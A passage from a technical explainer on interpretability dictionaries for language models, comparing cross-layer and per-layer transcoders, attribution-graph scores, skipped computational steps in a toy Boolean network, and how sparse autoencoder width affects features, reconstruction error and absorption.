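- The *average path length* is the number of arrows between the prompt and the output, averaged over paths according to their strength.

In an example graph, the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node. The latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8, so it is $(1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/1.8 \approx 0.67$.

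The team reported these scores for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents in total for each method:

| Score | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The cross-layer transcoder has the same number of latents but about nine times as many decoder weights. With equal training compute, it did better on some measures and about the same on others.

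Shorter paths could account for most of the gap in the replacement score. If 80% of the input at each step comes from tokens and latents, the share that remains after 2.3 steps is $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. With 78% and 3.7 steps, it is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. These rough estimates are close to the reported scores of 0.61 and 0.37. A dictionary can therefore get a higher replacement score by using fewer steps, even if it explains each step no better and the model itself takes more steps.

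Some of the shortening is clearly useful. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT replaced with latents at layer 1. Models may need such repetition because the residual stream in many of them, including this one, grows from layer to layer, and a feature becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it.

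But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and then the two groups reinforcing each other. The CLT graph did not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the exchange also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism.

### Checking a graph against the model

Since a graph describes the replacement model, researchers have to test it by intervening on the original. The main example in Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas latents activate Texas latents, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and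 activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, which the CLT included rather than skipped.

Some successful interventions are less informative. To test an arrow from one latent to the next, researchers write the first latent's decoder directions into the model and measure the second latent with its encoder. This nearly repeats the calculation that produced the arrow, so success adds little evidence. The meaningful tests measure later effects, especially changes in the model's answer.

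Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. The effects on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted. They also made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the models diverged more over later layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar problems, so these tests don't show that merging layers caused the mismatch.

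Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Error nodes sometimes block an explanation completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

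Other groups have reproduced many of these results on smaller models. *The circuits research landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) presents work by researchers from five organisations, who found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. The skip transcoders described earlier reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately than plain ones, but this did not improve their replacement scores on GPT-2. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These can't be compared directly with the scores for the 18-layer model, since the models differ.

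The replications also raised a doubt about the form of the explanations. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show latents that each respond to certain combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Such a table can give the right answers without showing how the model computes them.

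### Two steps that become one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, presents a network small enough to check directly. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP compares the inputs in each pair:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
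$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a and b differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second MLP then combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The answer $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so superposition does not complicate the test.

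The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using only eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each activated on one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four activated on matching pairs. A per-layer transcoder was also perfectly accurate, but its second-layer latents read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the model does.

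A latent of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ shows how a lookup table can skip the intermediate step. It recognises the combination (1, −1, 1, −1) directly from the inputs:

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f | g + h | Model's answer | Lookup latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), first MLP's output removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

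The last row shows the difference. Without the first MLP's output, the model can't compute the answer, but the lookup latent still predicts that the second MLP will write it. The graph scores wouldn't detect this, because with perfect reconstruction the error nodes are empty, and both the CLT and the per-layer transcoder would score 1 for replacement and completeness.

In online discussion of the result, one reader asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that a false account matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output on every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply. The lookup table supports that reply. Four latents like the one above, one for each choice of signs in $\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3$, give the model's exact answer for *all* inputs between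 −1 and 1, not only the 16 in the training data. Outside that range, the table can be wrong. For (2, −1, 0.5, 0), the model returns 1 and the table returns 0.5. New inputs may therefore expose a skipped step, but removing the intermediate values tests for it directly.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute this function, and asked whether it matters if the CLT shows one step. It matters if the purpose is to learn how this network works, because this network computes the function in two steps.

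### Why extra decoders are nearly free

Training favors the lookup table because the loss penalizes active latents and hardly penalizes additional decoders. When the answer is true, the model's own method uses three active neurons, two in the first MLP and one in the second, while the lookup table uses one active latent.

Ameisen and colleagues used the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\,a^\ell_i\big),$$

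where $\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$ is the length of all the latent's decoder directions joined into one long vector, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ and the latent's activity are both 1, and each decoder direction has length 1. The penalties, in units of $\lambda$, are then:

| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One latent that writes to one layer | tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 |
| One latent that writes to four layers | tanh(√4) ≈ 0.96 |
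| Four latents that write to one layer each | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 |

Adding three decoders increases the sparsity penalty by 0.20, while adding three latents increases it by 2.29. A TopK design counts only active latents, so the extra decoders don't affect the count.

The crosscoders described earlier avoided part of this bias by adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder directions. The Boolean network study proposed the same change for CLTs, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models found that it made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers. This may be because the tanh function levels off at 1. In the example, adding the lengths gives 4 instead of 2 but raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 1.00. A penalty outside the tanh, or a limit on how many layers a latent can write to, might work better.

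### Signs of skipped steps in language models

No one has a complete list of the steps in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* compares a CLT with per-layer transcoders, both trained on GPT-2 small with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at all layers. The paper also traces 60 prompts through Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, the layers contributed about equally to the output, but with a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution came from the first two layers.

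Skipped steps would produce both patterns, but a CLT should also produce them if it correctly merges features that early layers write and later layers amplify. Not every CLT favours the first layers. One team in the multi-lab replications found that the number of active latents generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The training method must therefore have a large effect on the pattern.

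In one case study, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" almost with certainty at the end of the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph included latents for words about selling and latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT graph, where the prediction depended mainly on latents for individual tokens in the first two layers. The per-layer graph suggests that the model combines general grammar with a memorised correction, while the CLT graph suggests that it has only memorised the text.

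One reader objected that the CLT might simply have missed a feature in this case. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the loss rewards missing such features, and that they were working on more cases. The interventions show that the verb latents capture something the model uses. But the two dictionaries came from different teams, so differences in training could also explain why only one contains those latents. More cases with matched dictionaries are needed to show that writing across layers is the cause.

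*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the input-output slopes of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with those of its per-layer transcoder. Nearly all the agreement came from latents that closely matched a single MLP neuron. The paper also measured how much of each latent's squared decoder length went to later layers in two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The share was usually above 80% for latents that matched no neuron, but only about 50% for a distinct group of late-layer latents that did match one.

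Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation, but they did not compare slopes for the CLTs themselves. Low similarity also can't show whether a cross-layer feature is real or a shortcut introduced by the CLT, because a feature that several layers produce together might not match any single neuron at the layer where the CLT reads it.

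### A shared budget for active latents

In the newest change to CLT training, *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that giving every layer the same number of active latents is wasteful because the middle layers are harder to reconstruct. Their method ranks the latents of all layers together, by activity multiplied by the joint length of each latent's decoder directions, and keeps a fixed total for each token.

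They tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer. All the dictionaries in this comparison are CLTs:

| Selection method | Active latents in total | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

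The comparison with ordinary TopK is the fairest because only the selection rule differs, and it shows modest gains. The JumpReLU dictionary missed its target of 360 active latents, and 41% of its latents had stopped activating. Cross-Layer TopK averaged 12 to 14 active latents in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one in the last layer. It reconstructed 27 layers better than ordinary TopK did, but the last nine worse. Fixing the total number of active latents also makes it easier to skip calculations for inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times faster than in the team's standard implementation.

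None of this removes the bias toward skipping steps. Layer 3 received 13.8 active latents although it is easy to reconstruct, and Zhuo and colleagues connect this with how easily early layers can write to later ones. Their ranking could even strengthen the bias, because each additional decoder direction increases a latent's joint length and makes it more likely to be selected. With ten latents reserved for each layer, by contrast, leaving a later layer's latents unused does not allow more active latents at early layers.

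Skipping steps can raise the replacement score, so the higher score doesn't show that the replacement model recovers the original's real steps. Zhuo and colleagues did not intervene on the model or compare their graphs with graphs from per-layer transcoders. Their results show that a shared budget gives a more accurate and complete replacement model, but not whether it follows the original's steps any better.

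### Hidden steps and skipped steps

An SAE at one layer does not show the steps that produce a feature. Per-layer transcoders can show these steps, but they also include repeated latents. A cross-layer transcoder that removes the repeats may also remove some of the steps, because its loss is lower with one latent than with two, even when the second would have computed something new.

The test for joint production removes an early layer's output inside the model to see whether a later layer depended on it. If it did, the researcher still has to determine whether the later layer amplified the same feature or computed another. In the Boolean network, the intermediate values and the answer lie along different directions, so the second step is easy to recognise. A new direction is weaker evidence of a second step in a language model, because the crosscoder experiments suggest that MLPs often write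 an existing feature along a new direction. The researcher would also have to check whether the two directions respond to different texts, as the verb latents did when they were active on lists unrelated to the MIT licence.

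## What does a wider dictionary find, and where do the gains stop?

A wider dictionary has latents for rarer features and reconstructs activations more accurately, but each increase in width helps less than the one before. Part of the error may remain at any width.

### Common and strong features come first

When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, training favours the features whose omission would increase the loss the most. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out which features these are, assuming that all features have perpendicular directions and that each latent represents only one feature.

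Suppose that feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, always with strength $s_i$. Without a latent for it, the SAE misses it completely, which adds $s_i^2$ to the squared error each time. With a latent, the SAE pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda s_i$. Ignoring shrinkage, the latent therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p_i\,(s_i^2 - \lambda s_i).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, four features might compare like this:

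| Feature | Share of tokens | Strength | Loss saved by a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.090 |
| B | 1% | 3 | 0.087 |
| C | 2% | 1 | 0.018 |
| D | 2% | 0.5 | 0.004 |

A dictionary with two latents would represent A and B. Feature B is the rarest of the four, but it is strong enough to be included. C would get a latent only at width three, and D only at width four.

Michaud and colleagues give every feature a strength of 1, so only frequency matters and a dictionary of width $N$ learns the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from the missing features falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a dictionary has to be four times as wide to halve that loss.

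### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first saw the effects of width in small models. Bricken and colleagues found an early case of feature splitting in the one-layer transformer they studied in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 strings, and a larger dictionary had three in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, with no counterpart among the related latents in the smallest.

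Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name many streets within them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out which concepts had no latent, they tested 100–200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Concepts that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. The frequency a concept needed to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

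This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet's training data or the dictionaries' training data matters. The text used to train the dictionaries closely resembled the text used to train Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet might represent rare concepts less strongly, or the dictionaries might have had too few examples to learn them.

A reconstruction can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own, through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

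### Nominal and live width

Many of the latents in these dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens of text. This can happen when a latent's input to the ReLU becomes negative on every training example. The latent then has no effect on the reconstruction, so training no longer adjusts it.

| Nominal width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
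| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues found that the number of live latents predicted coverage better than total width did. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled concept frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

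The count of dead latents is approximate, because some latents counted as dead may activate only rarely. A latent that activated at random once in 12 million tokens on average would have a 43% chance of staying inactive throughout a 10-million-token sample.

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Training compute grows faster than the width. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, ten times as many features require ten times as much training data. Compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it grows a hundredfold. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, even for the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding all the features in all layers with their method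 would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

### Features without latents distort the others

If a dictionary is too narrow to represent a feature, the feature can leak into the latents the dictionary has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two perpendicular features and an SAE with only one latent.

In one version, feature $f_2$ can be present only when $f_1$ is, as "capital city" implies "city". $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs, and $f_2$ is present on a fifth of those. Ideally, the latent would represent only $f_1$, but in the trained SAE its direction contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$.

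The reconstruction error explains why. Suppose that the latent reads and writes along the same direction, and leave out the biases and the sparsity penalty. The error is then smallest when the direction is proportional to $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$:

| Latent's direction | Squared error, $f_1$ alone | Squared error, both present | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$, scaled to length 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

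The mixed latent adds a little "capital" to its reconstruction of every city, so each reconstruction is slightly wrong, but the error on capitals is much smaller than it would be without the mixing. Capitals are common enough that this reduces the average error by about a quarter. However, the latent no longer detects either property cleanly.

A higher sparsity penalty doesn't stop the latent from mixing in $f_2$ here, because $f_2$ never occurs alone and so including it doesn't make the latent active on more inputs. If $f_2$ can also occur alone but is more likely when $f_1$ is present, a high enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a *negative* amount of $f_2$, and the penalty again makes no difference. If the features are independent, the latent learns $f_1$ correctly, and the decoder bias includes the average amount of $f_2$.

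Widening the dictionary to add a second latent solves the problem for features that are merely correlated. For nested features such as cities and capitals, it can replace the problem with another error, absorption.

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They made two copies of a trained SAE, added 64 latents to one, and trained both on the same additional text. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' decoder directions should change along the directions of the new ones. They measured this change and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. They measured decoder directions because absorption mainly changes when a latent activates and should not change the parent's decoder direction.

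On Gemma, the effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined with width but was still above zero at 65,536, the greatest width tested. Part of the decline may come from the test's design, since 64 new latents increase a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. The small effect at the greatest width is also hard to interpret, because new latents lie in directions where the activations vary a lot, and ordinary training changes may favour those directions over random ones. The strong effect in narrow dictionaries, together with the toy model, is better evidence that hedging occurs in language models.

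### How fast the error falls

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the training loss of their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet fell roughly as a power law as they used more computation. A month later, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. They studied reconstruction error as a function of width and found that a power law plus a constant fitted it best. The constant is an estimate of the error that would remain with an infinitely wide dictionary. Researchers call such unexplained variance the dark matter of SAEs.

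Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They used seven dictionaries from Gemma Scope with about 60 active latents per token. If $W$ is the width, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}.$$

| Width | Part that falls with width | Total unexplained |
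|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| Infinite (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.186 |

Each eightfold increase in width roughly halves the gap between the total and its floor, so the total falls by 0.06 with the first increase and 0.03 with the second. If the same curve held at larger widths, a dictionary would need about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the floor.

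No one has observed this floor. The widest dictionary in the fit has about a million latents and still leaves 0.22 of the variance unexplained. A slightly different curve fitted to similar data could have quite a different limit. When the same team kept the dictionaries but chose the active latents with a slower, more accurate algorithm, the unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%, but the fitted floor fell from 0.186 to 0.136. The floor also applies only to a fixed number of active latents, because allowing more reduces part of the error.

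### What the residual contains

A large part of an SAE's error is a simple function of the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 activations to make $Bx$ as close as possible to the error $x - \hat{x}$, then tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, $Bx$ accounted for 15–72% of the variance of the error, with a smaller share for wider dictionaries. A linear formula also predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

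For example, suppose the activations have three perpendicular features and the dictionary has learned only two. If the SAE reconstructs those two perfectly, the error is the part of $x$ along the third direction, which a matrix can compute exactly from $x$. The same would be true if the third direction carried noise instead of a feature. A linearly predictable error therefore shows that the dictionary is missing some directions, but not whether those directions are features.

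Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest of the error nonlinear. In the layer-20 dictionaries, the nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 of the activation's variance whatever the width. Combining this with the fitted curve divides the unexplained variance into three parts:

| Width | Falls with width | Linear, constant | Nonlinear, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
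| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

They attribute the falling part to sparse features for which the dictionary has no latent yet. The constant linear part may be dense structure in the activations that no small set of latents can describe. They suggest that the nonlinear part comes mostly from errors in features the SAE has learned, such as a latent with the wrong activity or a slightly wrong direction.

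Several tests support this division, though not strongly. The researchers trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error from a dictionary with 16,384 latents. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer unlearned features, but they are small. The researchers also added known amounts of noise to artificial activations. Their method estimated these amounts well when the activations were built from real SAE latents, but failed when they were built from random directions.

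The nonlinear error may also be constant only at certain layers. It stayed constant as width increased in the middle layers of both Gemma models that the team tested, but fell somewhat at other layers. The extrapolation to wider dictionaries depends on this error staying constant.

The nonlinear error still matters to the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the error restored. The badly reconstructed tokens were also mostly the same at every dictionary width.

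### Noise, weak encoders and curved features

Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from dense structure, such as random noise spread over every dimension. Suppose the noise is equally strong in 3,000 perpendicular directions. Any fixed set of 60 of these directions captures only 2% of the noise. A wider dictionary offers more sets of 60 latents to choose from, so the error falls slowly as width grows, but the latents that produce this gain would fit noise instead of representing features.

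A second possibility is that the dictionary has the right latents but the encoder selects or scales them badly. An SAE's encoder selects and scales latents in a single step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that one such step cannot, in general, find the correct sparse combination, even when another method could. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap for purely linear readouts. To recover every combination of a given number of active features, a linear readout needs a space whose dimension grows almost as the square of that number. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activation, can do this with a dimension that grows almost in proportion to the number. Leaving out constants, 60 active features would require about 3,600 dimensions for a linear readout and 60 times a logarithmic factor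 for sparse optimisation.

In the paper with the proof, better encoders produced more accurate sparse codes and more interpretable features in language models. But when Engels and colleagues tried the more accurate selection algorithm on the Gemma dictionaries, the nonlinear error only fell from 0.122 to 0.117, so a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause there. However, they kept dictionaries that had been trained with the usual encoder, so their experiment doesn't show how much error would remain if the dictionaries had been trained with a stronger one.

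Some features may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, where position on a circle carries the information. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct any point on a circle, but most points need two of them. With more latents around the circle, one active latent can come close to each point. If only the nearest latent is active, the average squared error is 5% of the squared radius with 8 evenly spaced latents and 0.6% with 24. Training might therefore keep adding latents to a circle that occurs often instead of learning a rare feature.

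Michaud and colleagues analyse when this would happen. They assume that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the dictionary assigns $n$ latents to it, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is again proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

1. At the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same whichever feature receives it. If it were worth more to one feature, moving a latent there would lower the loss.
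2. The number of latents for feature $i$ is therefore proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$.
3. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, this number falls off so quickly that the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents, however wide the dictionary becomes. The number of features with any latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times wider would cover only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because nearly all the other latents went to one common curved feature.

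Whether this happens in language models is unknown, because it depends on the true frequencies and shapes of their features. One reason for doubt is that when the strength of a curved feature varied as well as its position, Michaud and colleagues' SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents and did not keep subdividing it. Curved features would also explain a slow decline better than they would explain a true floor, since $n^{-\beta}$ eventually approaches zero. Over the widths tested so far, a slow decline and a floor could look alike.

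### More latents at the same site

None of these explanations involves the other layers, and removing the whole residual would not reveal what those layers do. A wider SAE receives the same vector as a narrower one, so it also could not tell apart the three cases in the earlier example with two MLPs.

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because features that several earlier layers produce jointly appear there in one place. They note that this cannot help with features that later layers complete. If the model writes half of a feature before the point where the autoencoder reads activations and half after it, a wider dictionary might reconstruct the first half more accurately, but it has no access to the second.

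Engels and colleagues predicted part of the SAE error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into that layer. Each component's reconstruction explained 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. Using these predictions could make error nodes in circuits somewhat smaller, but most of the error remained unexplained.

### Comparisons from 2026

Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries of several widths for the same model, which lets researchers check whether a finding depends on width. Two studies from 2026 did so and got different answers.

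*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examines how fine-tuning on one of four tasks changes Gemma 3 1B internally. The study finds the main directions in which fine-tuning shifts the activations, applies each one to the original model's activations, and records which latents switch on or off. A language model then classifies the most affected latents by their descriptions, labelling a latent "collateral" if it seems unrelated to the task, such as one representing a piece of trivia. The table shows the share of these latents labelled collateral at layer 22 of 26.

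| Task | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | 262,144 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 42.5% | 26% | 12% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| School mathematics | 37% | 33% | 15% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The share fell in three of the four tasks. The paper suggests that narrow dictionaries combine unrelated concepts in one latent, so a change to one concept appears to affect the others. Hedging would have this effect.

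The samples are small, though, with 10 to 50 latents behind each percentage, so the fall from 40% to 10% is from four latents to one. Over all four tasks, the collateral count drops from 35 of 90 to 13 of 90, which is harder to attribute to chance, but latents affected by the same direction are not independent. The study also looked only at the ten most affected latents for each direction, so its percentages describe what kinds of latents these were, not how many latents changed. At layer 7 there was no consistent trend, and for school mathematics the share rose from 30% to 50%.

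*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found much less dependence on width in Gemma 3 27B. It measures the overlap between two sentences as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. With 16,384 latents, the average overlap was 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed from Cyrillic to Latin, and 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded. It was 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between English and Russian sentences with unrelated meanings.

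With 262,144 latents, every overlap was lower, but the order of the four comparisons and the pattern across layers were almost the same. Karne attributes the lower values to sparser activity in the wider dictionary. Feature splitting could also contribute. If one latent for a topic split into an English latent and a Russian latent, the two sentences would no longer have that latent in common, even though the model's activations had not changed.

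The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of claim. Karne compares conditions within one dictionary, so a change that lowers all the overlaps leaves the ranking of conditions intact. The fine-tuning study counts latents by their descriptions, which can change when the dictionary does. Karne did not repeat the study's main test, which checked whether latents labelled with a topic also respond to it in Serbian, at the greater width. The result of that test would be more sensitive to splitting than an average overlap is.

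## Why can a wider dictionary damage the features it had?

A wider dictionary can change the latents a narrower one had, as well as add new ones, because training adjusts all the latents together. A new specific latent can change which inputs activate an old general one. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stop responding to "short" once the dictionary has a latent for "short".

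### Splitting, absorption and composition

A wider dictionary can split a latent into several narrower ones, and its specific latents can absorb cases from a general one. It can also cause *composition*, where one latent represents a combination of independent properties, such as "blue square", instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to find. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Together the two latents cover the letter. To detect such pairs, they trained a simple classifier on the most useful latent, then on the two most useful, and counted a split if the second latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

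Absorption is harder to notice because people usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it. Those texts may all contain the feature, but they don't include the ones where the latent should have activated and didn't.

A wider dictionary can also lose features through composition, when a single latent represents a combination of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active for each object. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, so that only one is active. If the colour and the shape each have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$ while the reconstruction stays perfect. But a blue square and a blue circle then have no active latent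 in common, so the dictionary no longer shows that both are blue.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $f_1$ be a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and $f_2$ a child feature, such as "short", that is present only when its parent is. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents and no biases, in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

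$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. At $\delta = 0$, each latent represents one feature. As $\delta$ rises, the child's decoder takes over the parent's share:

1. If only the parent is present, latent 1 has an activity of 1 and latent 2 is silent. The reconstruction is $f_1$, which is correct.
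2. If both are present, latent 1 has an activity of $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has an activity of 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, which is also correct.

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty changes. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with its child with probability $p_{11}$, the expected sum of the two activities is

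$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$
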